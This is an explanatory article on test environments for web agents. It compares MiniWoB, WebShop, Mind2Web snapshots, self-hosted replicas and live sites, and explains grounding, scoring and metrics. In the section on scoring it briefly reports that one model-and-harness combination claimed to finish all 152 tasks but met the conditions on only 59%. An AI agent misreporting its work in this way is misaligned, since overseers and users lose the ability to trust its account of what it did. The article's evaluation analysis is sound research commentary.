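# Live, Cached and Simplified Websites as Test Environments for Web Agents

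## What a web agent's test environment consists of

A web agent is an AI system that completes tasks by reading web pages and acting in a browser. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "find the cheapest used Honda Civic with under 30,000 miles", and the agent clicks, types and scrolls until it reports that the task is done. A large language model usually makes the decisions. Researchers test an agent by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. The test environment consists of the pages the agent encounters during these tasks and the rules for how those pages respond to its actions.

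Some test environments consist of small pages that researchers wrote for the purpose. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses copies of real pages, stored while people carried out tasks on them. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) runs its own working sites. WebVoyager sends agents to public websites, and is the most widely used live test according to *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025). A success rate in one of these environments can't be assumed to hold in another. The easiest way to see why is to follow a single action.

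### One action, from instruction to changed page

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) use the example of renting a truck at the lowest rate on a car rental site. Once the agent has filled in a pick-up place and a date, it has to press a button labelled "Find Your Truck" to see which trucks are available.

The agent needs some view of the page. A browser builds every page from a Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of elements such as buttons, fields and text blocks, and the agent can receive this tree as HTML text. The text is long. For one page with 423 elements, Zheng and colleagues counted 186,490 tokens of HTML (tokens are a language model's units of input), compared with 1,445 for a screenshot. The accessibility tree is more compact. It keeps only the DOM elements relevant to displaying the page's contents and gives the role, text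 and properties of each. *WebCanvas* (2024) filters this tree further, into a numbered list with entries such as "[1] input 'search'". A screenshot adds layout and position, and sometimes shows elements that the tree misses.

The harness, the software that connects a model to the browser, determines which of these views the agent gets and what actions it can take. Of the eleven harnesses that *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) ran on one set of tasks, some supply an element tree plus a screenshot, one supplies only text, and five supply only screenshots and expect pointer coordinates in return.

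The agent then picks an action, which Zheng and colleagues write as a triple (*e*, *o*, *v*) of element, operation and value. Here *e* is the "Find Your Truck" button, *o* is a click and *v* is empty; for typing a date, *v* would be something like 12/10/2023. Their formula for the choice at step *t* is

aₜ = π(sₜ, T, {a₁, …, aₜ₋₁})

where sₜ is the current view, T the task, the remaining terms the actions so far, and π the agent's way of choosing. In practice the model only produces a description of the click, and the harness has to turn that description into a browser event aimed at one particular element. Researchers call this step grounding. Numbered elements make it easy: in the environment that Zhou and colleagues built, the command "click [1582]" presses the "Add to Cart" button that carries that number. Descriptions are riskier. One page in the tests by Zheng and colleagues had three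 identical "Schedule" buttons, which their text-based method could not tell apart.

Last, the page changes to sₜ₊₁ = S(aₜ), where S is the website. The site returns a list of trucks and prices, the agent receives the new view, and the cycle starts again. The kinds of test environment differ in S, meaning what the site contains and whether it responds at all.

### The same truck in five environments

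A simplified version of the rental site might have only three fields, a button and a list of four trucks with invented prices. Clicking the button works because the researchers wrote a small script for it.

A cached snapshot is a stored copy of a page from one step of a recorded visit. The agent sees the rental company's actual page, including menus and banners, but clicking has no effect. The test compares the agent's proposed action with the one a human annotator took, then moves on to the next stored page whether or not they match.

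A replayed archive also keeps the network traffic. Deng and colleagues saved such an archive with each recorded visit so that others could replay the interaction. The button can now bring back a list of trucks if the recording holds the server's reply to that search, but it may not hold a reply for a different date.

A self-hosted site is a working web application that researchers run on their own machines and can reset. The trucks are stored in a database, and the agent can search any dates the software accepts. It can also complete the reservation, because the researchers restore the original data afterwards. A replica is a self-hosted site that imitates a particular commercial website. *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers 153 replicas.

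The live website is the public site, which the researchers don't control. It shows current prices, so the cheapest truck may be a different one tomorrow. The company may also redesign its form. Either change can alter or invalidate the task, a problem called content drift. There is also a limit on how far the agent may go. Zheng and colleagues barred logins and final submissions in their live tests, so under their rules an agent told to "rent a truck" would stop before submitting the rental.

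Offline evaluation scores an agent's predicted actions on stored pages that do not respond to them. Online evaluation scores an agent as it acts on pages that do respond. Those pages may be live or simulated, so an "online" result does not necessarily come from the real web.

### Realism, page complexity and route freedom

Realism is how closely an environment resembles the real web. An environment can be realistic in some respects and not others. A cached snapshot has the exact text and layout of a real page but none of its behaviour. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) had AI systems generate artificial sites and then add pop-up advertisements, cookie prompts and network delays, arguing that self-hosted sites are usually too clean. The replicas by Wang and colleagues follow the original layout but replace interactive maps and real-time tickers with static stand-ins or approximations.

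Page complexity is how much a page contains and how hard the right element is to pick out. The simplest measure is the number of elements. Deng and colleagues report an average of 1,135 per page in their recordings of real sites and 28 in an older set of simplified pages. Nesting, look-alike buttons and the type of control also matter. The rail-ticket site in *WebPageBench* can present the same date as a pop-up calendar, which takes one click, or as a text field, where the agent must type the date in the right format. A real page can be simple, and a researcher can write a crowded artificial one.

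Route freedom is the extent to which an agent can earn credit for a path other than the reference route, which is the sequence of actions a human annotator recorded for the task. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the annotator clicked "More" and then, on a second page, "Natural products database". The model under test instead chose a "Natural products information" link on the first page that led directly to the target. A comparison with the recorded clicks marks this shorter route wrong.

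Both the pages and the scoring can take away an agent's freedom to choose different clicks from the annotator's. A snapshot lacks the page that a different click would open. A working site has that page, but the agent gets no credit for reaching it if the scorer accepts only the annotator's clicks.

A live website is realistic and lets an agent take many routes, so these two properties are easy to confuse, but a test environment can have one without the other. Zhou and colleagues mark them separately in their comparison of earlier tests. They count *Mind2Web* as realistic but without dynamic interaction, and MiniWoB++, a set of miniature pages, and WebShop, a simulated shop, as dynamic but not realistic. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) draws a similar contrast between mock sites, which offer few interface designs, and cached copies of real sites, which leave an agent little room to explore.

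In the table below, the last column covers only the routes that the pages support. Scoring can narrow them further.

| Environment | Realism | Page complexity | Route freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified page | Researchers write the page and its behaviour | Low by design | Any route the page's script supports |
| Cached snapshot | Real page, frozen at one moment | That of the original page | The reference route, one step at a time |
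| Replayed archive | Real page, with recorded server replies | That of the original page | Routes for which the archive holds replies |
| Self-hosted site | Working application, sometimes a replica | Depends on the software and how much of a site the researchers rebuild | Any route the application supports |
| Live website | The real site as it is that day | Whatever the site serves | Any route the site offers, within the researchers' safety rules |

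### Three ways of scoring

A test environment needs a check outside the agent to decide whether a task is finished, because the agent's own report is unreliable. Emelyanov and colleagues recorded agents' reports alongside an independent check, and one combination of model and harness reported finishing all 152 tasks but met the conditions on 59% of them.

The method that requires the fewest resources is to match the agent's actions against the reference route. An action counts if it has the right element and the right operation, including any value the agent types. The step success rate is the share of actions that match. The task success rate is the share of tasks judged complete, and this method applies a strict standard, since every step must match. The recorded tasks in *Mind2Web* take 7.3 actions on average, and an agent that got 90% of its steps right, with independent errors, would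 complete seven steps without error slightly less than half the time. The method needs no working site and produces the same result every time, but it counts valid alternatives as errors.

A state check is a program that inspects the data or page state the agent left behind to decide whether the agent succeeded. For the truck, it would look in the reservations table for a new entry with the right dates and the cheapest vehicle, whether the agent had sorted the list by price or read all of it. In one task from Zhou and colleagues, the agent must write a forum post about whether one needs a car in New York. The program finds the newest post, checks from its address that it is in the right forum, and looks for the required words in the text. Wang and colleagues compare the whole database before and after the run, so an agent that booked the right truck but also changed the customer's address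 would fail.

State checks are not always purely mechanical. Many tasks end in an answer without changing the data, and Zhou and colleagues use a language model to compare loosely worded answers, such as travel times, with the correct one. State checks can also restrict how the agent completes a task. Some of those in *WebHarbor* also require that the agent visited certain pages, and *WebHarbor* acknowledges that its scripts may miss valid solutions. *WebPageBench* uses a log of events that the site writes during the run, which can include intermediate steps.

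All of this requires access to the site's data or internal events, which outside researchers do not have on a live website, so people or language models usually judge the runs there. In the study by Xue and colleagues, at least two annotators labelled every run from its screenshots and action history, and a third settled disagreements. Their model judge first lists what the task requires (for the truck, presumably the place, the date and the lowest rate). It then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, keeps those above a threshold, and gives a verdict based on the remaining screenshots and the list of actions. This method can assess a run whatever route the agent took, but it depends on what the screenshots happen to show. If the agent never scrolled to the end of the price list, a judge may have no way to tell whether the truck was the cheapest.

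### What goes into a score

A figure such as "completes 60% of tasks" therefore depends on the environment, the tasks, the harness and the scoring as well as on the model. A task's wording alone does not determine its difficulty. Xue and colleagues point out that the same goal can be much harder on one website than on another, depending on how the sites are designed.

The harness can matter as much as the choice of model. Zheng and colleagues kept the model (GPT-4V), the recorded pages and the matching rule the same and varied only the grounding, the step that identifies which page element to act on. On 30 tasks, the step success rate was 16.1% when software searched the page for an element with the text and type the model had named, 39.1% when the model chose from a list of candidates, and 61.9% when people located the element the model had described. The differences are large, although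 the sample is small.

*WebHarbor* reports newer figures from 306 tasks on its replicas. With a harness that works through screenshots and mouse actions, GPT-4.1 scores 26.4% and GPT-5.5 scores 26.9% by state check. With OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that Wang and colleagues equipped with browser tools, GPT-4.1 falls to 1.0% and GPT-5.5 rises to 79.7%. Judging by the first harness alone, the newer model would seem no better at using websites.

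The scoring method also changes the results, though less. When an AI judge replaced the state check, GPT-4.1's score rose from 26.4% to 37.9%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 79.7% to 90.7%. The usual disagreement between the two methods is probably larger, because Wang and colleagues had already dropped tasks on which the methods often differed.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent harnesses, concludes that researchers should report a browser agent's success as a property of the model and harness together. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, illustrate this with two models that score 62 and 58 on the same test. If both ran in the same harness under the same conditions, the four-point gap is evidence of a difference between the models, at least in that setup. If each ran in a harness tuned by its own developers,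 the scores compare two complete systems, and the better model may have the lower score.

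## Simplified pages and a simulated shop

In the late 2010s, researchers tried to train web agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries some actions and gets a reward if the attempt succeeds, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. This takes a very large number of attempts, so the page has to reset quickly and a program has to do the grading. Public websites are poorly suited to both. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform for this kind of training, on which agents use low-level mouse and keyboard actions. Its set of small synthetic tasks is called MiniWoB.

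### Miniature pages for trial and error

A MiniWoB task is a page of 160 by 210 pixels with a written instruction, such as ticking certain checkboxes and pressing "Submit", or finding one person's email and forwarding it to someone else. In most tasks, a script returns a single reward at the end of the attempt, +1 for success and −1 for failure. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) started from a public set of 80 tasks and kept the 40 that an agent could complete by clicking elements and typing words from the instruction. Many of the other tasks needed specialised skills, such as computing the angle between two lines.

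The pages are small because an untrained agent has to succeed by chance before it can learn anything. Suppose a page has 20 elements and the task takes three particular clicks in order. Random clicking succeeds about once in 20³ = 8,000 attempts, which a computer can work through. Liu and colleagues also adapted Alaska Airlines' mobile flight search form, which has over 200 elements and takes at least 11 actions to fill in. They estimated a random agent's chance of earning any reward there at less than 10⁻²⁰.

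A common remedy was to train the agent to copy human demonstrations first. Liu and colleagues found that an agent trained this way often pressed "Submit" before it had ticked every box, probably because that click occurred in all the demonstrations while the boxes varied. It also got stuck ticking and unticking the same box. They instead turned each demonstration into a loose template, such as "click an email title, click Forward, type an address, click Send", and let the agent experiment only within these templates. With one demonstration, the agent earned an average reward of 0.97 out of 1 on the basic version of the airline form. The form came from a real airline, but Liu and colleagues had replaced the airline's server with a short script and fixed the date at 1 March 2017.

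The same paper introduced MiniWoB++, which adds tasks with longer sequences, looser wording and layouts that change between attempts. One task requires ticking 5 to 12 boxes, up from at most six in the original, and another uses synonyms for the labels on the page. The template method reached 84% on the long checkbox task. Copying followed by reinforcement learning scored 0% on that task and on another that required an action on every matching post in a social media feed.

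Later work removed most of these difficulties. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) trained an agent on a flight-booking page with about 100 elements and more than 14 million possible instructions. At first a program correctly filled in all but a field or so of the form, and it then gradually left more for the agent to complete. The agent reached 100% success on several of the harder tasks without human demonstrations. The agent in *From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) worked from screenshots alone and outperformed human crowdworkers on MiniWoB++.

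### What MiniWoB scores mean now

General-purpose language models don't need thousands of attempts on each page, and most researchers who test them on MiniWoB now use it as a quick check of basic skills. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which put several web agent tests behind one interface, ran 125 task types with a limit of ten steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 69.8% of 625 attempts and GPT-4o completed 63.8%. In *new-results*, the contributor jaiswala uploaded runs from August 2025 that used the same general-purpose agent. GPT-5 scored 71.5%, GPT-5-mini 71.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 70.7% and GPT-5-nano 64.8%, each with a standard error of just under two points.

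These models are more than a year old, but their MiniWoB scores were already close together. The same upload covers WorkArena-L2, a set of office workflows on a business software platform, where GPT-5 scored 69.4%, GPT-5-mini 47.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 40.4% and GPT-5-nano 3.4%. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model, trails GPT-5 by seven points on MiniWoB and by 66 on WorkArena-L2, so anyone choosing between them by MiniWoB score would have had little warning of the larger gap.

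It is less clear why the scores level off near 70%, given that much older specialised agents did better on many of the tasks. The harness is a plausible cause, because in these runs the model received the accessibility tree without a screenshot and acted by naming numbered elements. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* omitted screenshots for MiniWoB on the grounds that the tasks did not require them, which seems doubtful for tasks about shapes, colours or angles. The uploaded results give only one overall score per model, so they can't show whether the harness is responsible.

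Individual tasks are still informative for small models because they show which page actions a model can't perform reliably. In *VLM Q-Learning* (2025), the open model xLAM completed 100% of attempts on a bare click test, 95.6% on pressing a named button, 52.2% on ticking checkboxes and 5.2% on ticking many checkboxes. *LifeMem* (2026) studies whether experience on simple pages carries over to realistic ones, using a curriculum with MiniWoB++ as the easy half and *Mind2Web* as the harder half.

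### A shop built from Amazon's catalogue

In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) objected that MiniWoB did not require long-range decisions across several pages. They built a simulated shop with 1,181,436 products scraped from amazon.com in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. Crowdworkers then wrote 12,087 shopping instructions, averaging about 16 words each. Each worker saw one product, with its title, category, attributes and buying options, and described it the way a customer might ask for it.

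The shop has four types of page: a search page with a search bar, a results page that lists products, an item page that shows one product with its options, and an item-detail page that gives further description. On the search page, the agent can submit a text query, written search[red shoes]. On the other pages it can only choose a button, as in choose[size 9]. Choosing "Buy" ends the attempt.

The search engine always returns the same products in the same order for a given query. It ranks them by how well their text matches the words of the query and shows the top 50, ten to a page. When Yao and colleagues used the whole instruction as the query, the intended product appeared among the first ten results nearly a third of the time and was missing from all 50 more than half of the time. People did better by rewriting the query. One searched for white shades "66 inches in width", found nothing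 suitable, and then tried "66 x 66" because sellers abbreviate.

WebShop has two versions of its pages. People used an HTML version in a browser, while all the models used a "simple" version, which strips each page down to its text and a list of the available buttons. Yao and colleagues preferred the simple version because raw pixels and mouse positions have little to do with the meaning of an action.

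### The reward, with numbers

WebShop pays a reward *r* between 0 and 1 for the purchase:

r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price]) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

U_att is the set of attributes that the instruction asks for and Y_att the set that the purchased product has. U_opt and Y_opt are the requested and selected options, such as colour or size. The bracketed term is 1 if the price is within the customer's limit and 0 otherwise. The factor r_type lowers the reward if the agent bought the wrong kind of thing, so that plant-based meat does not earn full marks as butter just because both are cruelty-free and come in packs of two. (The thresholds printed for r_type in the appendix would give even the intended product only 0.5, so they presumably contain a mistake.)

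One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain, with puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. Behind it are two attributes, "waterproof" and "soft sole", and one option, the colour. The denominator is therefore 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Suppose the agent buys waterproof sneakers for $75 and selects black and blue, but the shoes lack the "soft sole" attribute. With r_type = 1, the reward is

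r = 1 × (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75

An agent that finds the right shoe but doesn't select the colour also gets (2 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. Both purchases count as failures, because the success rate is the share of attempts with a reward of exactly 1. The task score is the average reward multiplied by 100, so each of these purchases counts as 75 towards it. An agent in WebShop can therefore have a task score of 60 and a success rate below 30%.

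The agent never sees the attributes. Yao and colleagues extracted frequent two-word phrases from product texts and kept 670 of them after a manual check, so a product described in other words can lose credit. To measure this, they re-scored 200 human purchases by hand and accepted synonyms. The average score rose from 74.9 to 76.3 for ordinary workers and from 81.5 to 89.9 for the most skilled, which suggests that the automatic reward is somewhat too strict, especially for the most skilled shoppers.

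### Many products, few moves

WebShop gives full credit for any product that meets the conditions. If the instruction asks for a red shirt, the agent doesn't have to find the particular one that the crowdworker saw. The agent also has far more freedom than a recorded route allows, because it can reach a product by any route, such as a single precise query, several vague ones, a long comparison of items or a return to the first item it opened.

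WebShop is open-ended about what to buy, but it gives the agent very few ways to operate a page. On a results page the agent can open one of ten products, turn the page or go back to the search. On an item page it can select an option, read the details, go back or buy. There is no shopping basket, address form, payment step, login or cookie banner, and no control that must be opened before use. The harness lists every legal button, so the agent can't misclick.

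Yao and colleagues built a program with access to the hidden attributes that tried every item and every combination of options in the search results and then bought the best one. Using the instruction itself as the query, the program succeeded on 85.4% of tasks. Even this crude query usually returned a suitable product, so the agents failed mostly because they did not recognise it or did not select the right options. Removing images made little difference to one trained agent, whose task score went from 60.6 to 60.3, as one would expect when both the instructions and the reward use only text.

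### From WebShop to Amazon and eBay

Yao and colleagues collected 1,012 human shopping sessions and trained the paper's main agent to imitate them. One language model learned to turn an instruction into a search query, and another learned to pick the button a person would have chosen. They trained a second version further with reinforcement learning. They compared both versions with a simple rule that searches for the exact text of the instruction and buys the first result without selecting any options.

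They then ran the same agents on amazon.com and ebay.com without retraining, using 100 of the 500 test instructions, and scored the purchases by hand with the reward formula. The table gives success rates.

| Shopper | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation learning | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
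| People | 50.0% (most skilled: 59.6%) | 65% | 40% |

The imitation agent appears to have lost almost nothing on Amazon and eight points on eBay. Yao and colleagues conclude that training in a simulated shop has positive value for real-world tasks. The results support a version of this conclusion, since the trained agents beat the rule-based baseline on both sites, by a wide margin in task score (61.5 against 45.8 on Amazon for the imitation agent).

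But the comparison is rough. With 100 instructions, a result of 27% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the true change from WebShop to Amazon could be a slight gain or a loss of ten points. Also, a program graded the WebShop purchases, while people graded the Amazon and eBay ones, and people had been more generous than the program in the earlier check. If they accepted synonyms here too, the Amazon and eBay figures are a little too high for a direct comparison.

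The rule baseline's success rate was twice as high on Amazon as in WebShop, which Yao and colleagues attribute to Amazon's better search engine. The imitation agent did not benefit in the same way, and its lead over the rule shrank from about 20 points in WebShop to eight on Amazon. Perhaps much of what the agent had learned was how to cope with WebShop's weak search. On eBay the lead was 14 points, and people also did much worse there than on Amazon. eBay prohibits some categories, including food, and its search sometimes returned nothing for a long query, so some instructions may have had no suitable product on the site.

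### What the agents saw on Amazon

The most important limit on the experiment is in how the agents received the real pages. Yao and colleagues wrote scripts that repeated the following steps until the agent chose to buy:

1. Download the HTML of the current Amazon page and extract the title, price, options and similar information.
2. Build the equivalent WebShop page from this information and reduce it to the simple text format.
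3. Work out which moves are legal on that type of page and give the list to the agent.
4. Convert the agent's choice into the address of another Amazon page.

The agents therefore never clicked anything on Amazon. Only searching and opening an item reached the site, and the scripts did both by requesting a web address. Selecting options and buying took place inside the researchers' interface, which was a sensible precaution but removed Amazon's controls for those steps from the test. The agents did not have to find the search bar, ignore sponsored panels, or work out which of several similar buttons belonged to the product. The scripts handled grounding, the step that made such a large difference in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

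A translator is arguably a legitimate part of a harness. Yao and colleagues call it straightforward to write, and a company could deploy an agent with one attached. But it worked on Amazon and eBay because both sites have the same underlying structure as WebShop: a search, a list of results, an item and its details. Someone has to write the translator for each new site and repair it when the site changes, and pages on a site organised differently may have no WebShop equivalent.

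The experiment thus tested whether a way of searching and comparing products still works with a different search engine and stock. The stock was only partly new, because WebShop's products came from amazon.com and crowdworkers had written the instructions about those products. This makes eBay the more demanding of the two tests. The result is good evidence that shopping decisions learned in a simulation can be useful elsewhere, but because the agents hardly dealt with real page structure, it is very weak evidence that they could have used Amazon's website.

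### WebShop in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use WebShop heavily, mostly to compare reinforcement learning methods for language models. It suits this work, as MiniWoB did, because it runs locally, resets at once and computes rewards automatically. *TAPO* (2026), which proposes one such method, reports success rates of 77.9% for a trained 7-billion-parameter model and 71.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Both are well above the 59.6% that the most skilled human shoppers achieved in 2022, although the set-ups probably differ.

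Larger models without this training do much worse. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) lists success rates of 23.7% for GPT-4o and 35.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both taken from earlier papers. If the conditions were similar, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the training succeeds about twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the small model was trained in this particular shop, with this search engine and this reward, so its higher score doesn't show that it is the better web agent.

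"WebShop" also refers to several different tests. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reduced shop with 1,000 products, goals written by a program and a limit of 15 steps. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) uses 100,000 products, 1,021 instructions written by people and a limit of 25 steps. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) allows 30 steps, and *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores its models on 128 held-out tasks.

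WebShop scores from different papers can be compared only if the number of products, the source of the goals and the step limit all match. In a trial run for *Repairs for Whom?*, a Llama model reached the 15-step limit in 80% of its attempts, so the study set the limit at 25. Goals written by a program presumably stay closer to the wording of the product data, whereas a person might write "puffy soles" for "soft sole". The size of the catalogue changes how many wrong products appear in the search results and how many right ones exist. Even the original code varies between runs because it draws prices and price limits at random when it starts, and *Repairs for Whom?* had to set the random seed to keep them constant.

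*ShopGym* (2026), a framework for simulating online shops, cites the newer shopping tests DeepShop, ShoppingBench, ShopSimulator and WebMall, the last of which spans several shops. These tests widen the range of shopping tasks but still cover only shopping.

Success in that domain leaves most of what people do on the web untested. Renting a truck involves a form in which the available vehicles depend on the place and dates, and often a calendar that the agent must open and page through. Posting to a forum or changing an account setting has a lasting result that the agent may need to check or undo. In WebShop, the agent types only search queries and makes every other decision by choosing from a list prepared by the harness, so a model could score 100% without filling in a form or entering a date. Yao and colleagues also point out that WebShop's data are American and in English.

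## Recorded pages that fix the route

WebShop is a working site with very simple pages. In *Mind2Web*, Deng and colleagues instead stored pages from real websites, with all their menus and look-alike buttons, but these pages don't respond to an agent's clicks. They wanted to develop a single agent that could handle any website, and they argued that simulations tend to oversimplify websites.

### How people recorded the tasks

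*Mind2Web* contains 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. Deng and colleagues divided travel, shopping, services, entertainment and information into 31 narrower domains and chose three to five sites for each, based on popularity in the United States. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, proposed the tasks. Each worker saw ten sample tasks from ChatGPT for inspiration but was not allowed to copy them. Workers had to describe a goal, such as finding out tomorrow's weather in New York, rather than the steps for reaching it.

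The workers then demonstrated the tasks in a browser. They began with an unrecorded practice run to learn their way around the site, close pop-up windows and clear any CAPTCHAs (puzzles that block automated visitors) so that these would not come back later. They returned to the home page, reset any values they had changed, and started the real demonstration. For each action, the worker first clicked on an element, and the recording tool highlighted it but blocked the click. The worker then chose an operation from a menu, and the tool carried it out. For actions that could affect other people, such as scheduling an appointment or posting a comment, workers used a "fake" click that the tool recorded but did not perform.

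The recordings store each page as a self-contained HTML file and as a DOM snapshot with layout and style. They also include the network traffic and a full trace of the interaction. The standard test needs only the pages.

Deng and colleagues checked all 2,411 demonstrations themselves. They discarded 61, reworded 390 task descriptions to fit the recorded actions, and removed unnecessary steps from 187 tasks, such as closing pop-ups and advertisements. Removing these steps makes the scoring less ambiguous, since an agent doesn't lose credit over whether to close a banner first, but it also makes the reference routes tidier than ordinary browsing. An agent that gets stuck whenever a cookie notice covers the page could still do well on these recordings. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they left out a significant part of the real web.

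The tasks are split into a training set of 1,009 and three test sets. The cross-task set has 252 new tasks on sites that occur in training, the cross-website set has 177 tasks on new sites in familiar areas, and the cross-domain set has 912 tasks from two areas absent from training, information and services. Zheng and colleagues later matched the stored pages with screenshots and had people check that the target elements were visible. Their cleaned version, Multimodal-Mind2Web, has 177, 142 and 694 tasks in these test sets, respectively, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those on the original.

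### Four metrics

In addition to the step and task success rates, Deng and colleagues report two measures that each cover one part of a step:

- **Element accuracy** is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable element.
- **Operation F1** measures how well the agent's operation, including any text it types or option it selects, overlaps with the annotator's.

F1 combines precision (the share of the agent's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the agent produced): F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the annotator's operation is "type New York" and the agent's is "type New York City", precision is 3/4, recall is 3/3, and F1 is 0.86. The step still fails because the typed value doesn't match the recorded one.

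Except for the task success rate, these figures are averaged within each task and then across tasks, so a task with three steps counts as much as one with fourteen.

The four metrics can give very different scores for the same agent. The best agent that Deng and colleagues trained used Flan-T5-XL, a language model fine-tuned on the training recordings. On the cross-task set, it had an element accuracy of 55.1%, an operation F1 of 75.7, a step success rate of 52.0% and a task success rate of 5.2%. Operation F1 is high partly because most actions are clicks. *Why Generate a Click?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a set of cross-website steps in which 781 of 973 actions were clicks, so a model that always answered "click" would name the right operation 80% of the time.

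If errors were independent, an agent with a step success rate of 52% would get all seven steps of a task right only about 1% of the time. The actual rate of 5.2% suggests that the correct steps are concentrated in the shorter or easier tasks.

The score also depends partly on how the agent filters the page's elements. The agents in *Mind2Web* used a small model to rank the elements and passed only the top 50 to a larger model. The right element was missing from those 50 in 11% to 15% of steps, so the larger model could not answer correctly in those steps.

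### One scored step

Suppose the annotator in the truck rental task typed a pick-up place, typed a date and then clicked "Find Your Truck". To test the third step, the evaluation program gives the agent the instruction, the stored page with both fields filled in, and a list of the annotator's two earlier actions, written in short lines such as "[button] Search -> CLICK".

An agent that chooses the text inside the right button, instead of the button itself, still counts as correct. Deng and colleagues find the nearest clickable element at or above the one the annotator chose, and accept that element and everything visible inside its box. They manually checked 100 cases where this rule picked a different element from the annotator's, and the check supported the rule.

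The agent might instead choose to press Enter in the date field, which submits the form on many sites. This counts as an error because the date field is the wrong element. Choosing the "Sign in" link is also an error.

In all three cases, the agent starts the fourth step with the stored list of trucks and a history that includes a click on "Find Your Truck", whether or not it chose that click. Each step therefore tests separately whether the agent can choose the right next action for someone who has followed the annotator's route so far.

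### Good routes that fail and mistakes that cost nothing

This procedure can make an agent look worse than it is, because it counts valid alternatives as failures. It can also make an agent look better than it is, because even after a mistake, the next page is always the one that a correct action produced.

Even a harmless difference in order can make an agent fail a task. An agent that enters the date before the pick-up place fails the first of these two steps. At the next step, the history shows the place already filled in, so the agent chooses the date and the step succeeds, but the one failed step means that the whole task fails.

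Steps that could be done in a different order are probably common. In *Region4Web*, Kwon and Lee (2026) analysed 15,394 pairs of consecutive actions in the *Mind2Web* recordings and found that 78% took place on a single page. Of the steps within a page, 52.9% neither added nor removed any DOM element. Many of these could presumably be swapped without affecting the outcome, although some have a natural order even when the page stays the same.

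The effect on the score can be large. Take an agent that always completes a certain seven-step task. At four of the steps there is only one sensible action, and at the other three there are two equally good ones, between which the agent chooses at random. It matches the whole reference route with probability

½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8

so its expected task success rate is 12.5%, although it never fails. Its expected step success rate is (4 + 1.5) / 7 = 79%.

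A second agent starts by choosing "car" instead of "truck" and does not correct the mistake. On a working site it would book the wrong vehicle every time. On the recorded pages, it still gets the truck pages from the second step onwards, and if it matches the other six actions, its step success rate is 86%. The step success rate therefore ranks an agent that always fails above one that always succeeds. The task success rate ranks them correctly, but at 12.5% for the first agent and 0% for the second, it gives a poor idea of how either performs.

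Recorded routes also don't test whether an agent can recover from its mistakes. Zheng and colleagues describe a case where GPT-4V identified that a phone number it had entered was in the wrong format and proposed a correction. A cleaned reference route contains no such errors, so an agent gets no credit for the ability to fix them.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, express the problem as a bound on the probability *J* that an agent completes a task on a working site:

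J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

*H* is the maximum number of steps. *M* is the offline score, the probability that the agent picks the recorded action on a recorded page. *η* is the probability that it picks a valid action other than the recorded one, so 1 − M − η is the probability that it picks an invalid action. *C* measures how much the pages the agent reaches on its own differ from those in the recordings. It is at least 1 and grows as the agent spends more time on pages that are rare in the recordings. The bound holds if every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action and the agent never reaches a page that is absent from the recordings. The second condition is a strong assumption for real websites.

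Suppose *H* = 7, *C* = 1 and *M* = 0.5. If all the mismatches are valid alternatives, *η* is 0.5 and the bound guarantees success. If *η* is 0.45, the bound guarantees a success rate of only 65%, and if *η* is 0.35, it falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The offline score is 50% in all three cases. A match with the recording is good evidence that the action was valid, but a mismatch can be either a mistake or a valid alternative, so a recording with one action per step gives *M* but not *η*.

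### The same 90 tasks on recorded and live pages

Zheng and colleagues made the best-known early comparison of agents' performance on stored pages and live websites. They ran four agents in both settings on 90 tasks, 30 from each *Mind2Web* test set. Two of the agents were versions of SeeAct, their own GPT-4V agent: one picks elements from a list ("textual choices"), and the other relies on people to locate them ("human grounding"). The table gives task success rates from this 2024 study, whose models are now several generations old.

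| Agent | Recorded pages, every step must match | Recorded pages, one error allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct, textual choices | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, human grounding | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

The largest change is in the third row, where SeeAct with textual choices completed 3 of 90 tasks on the recorded pages and 34 on the live sites. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

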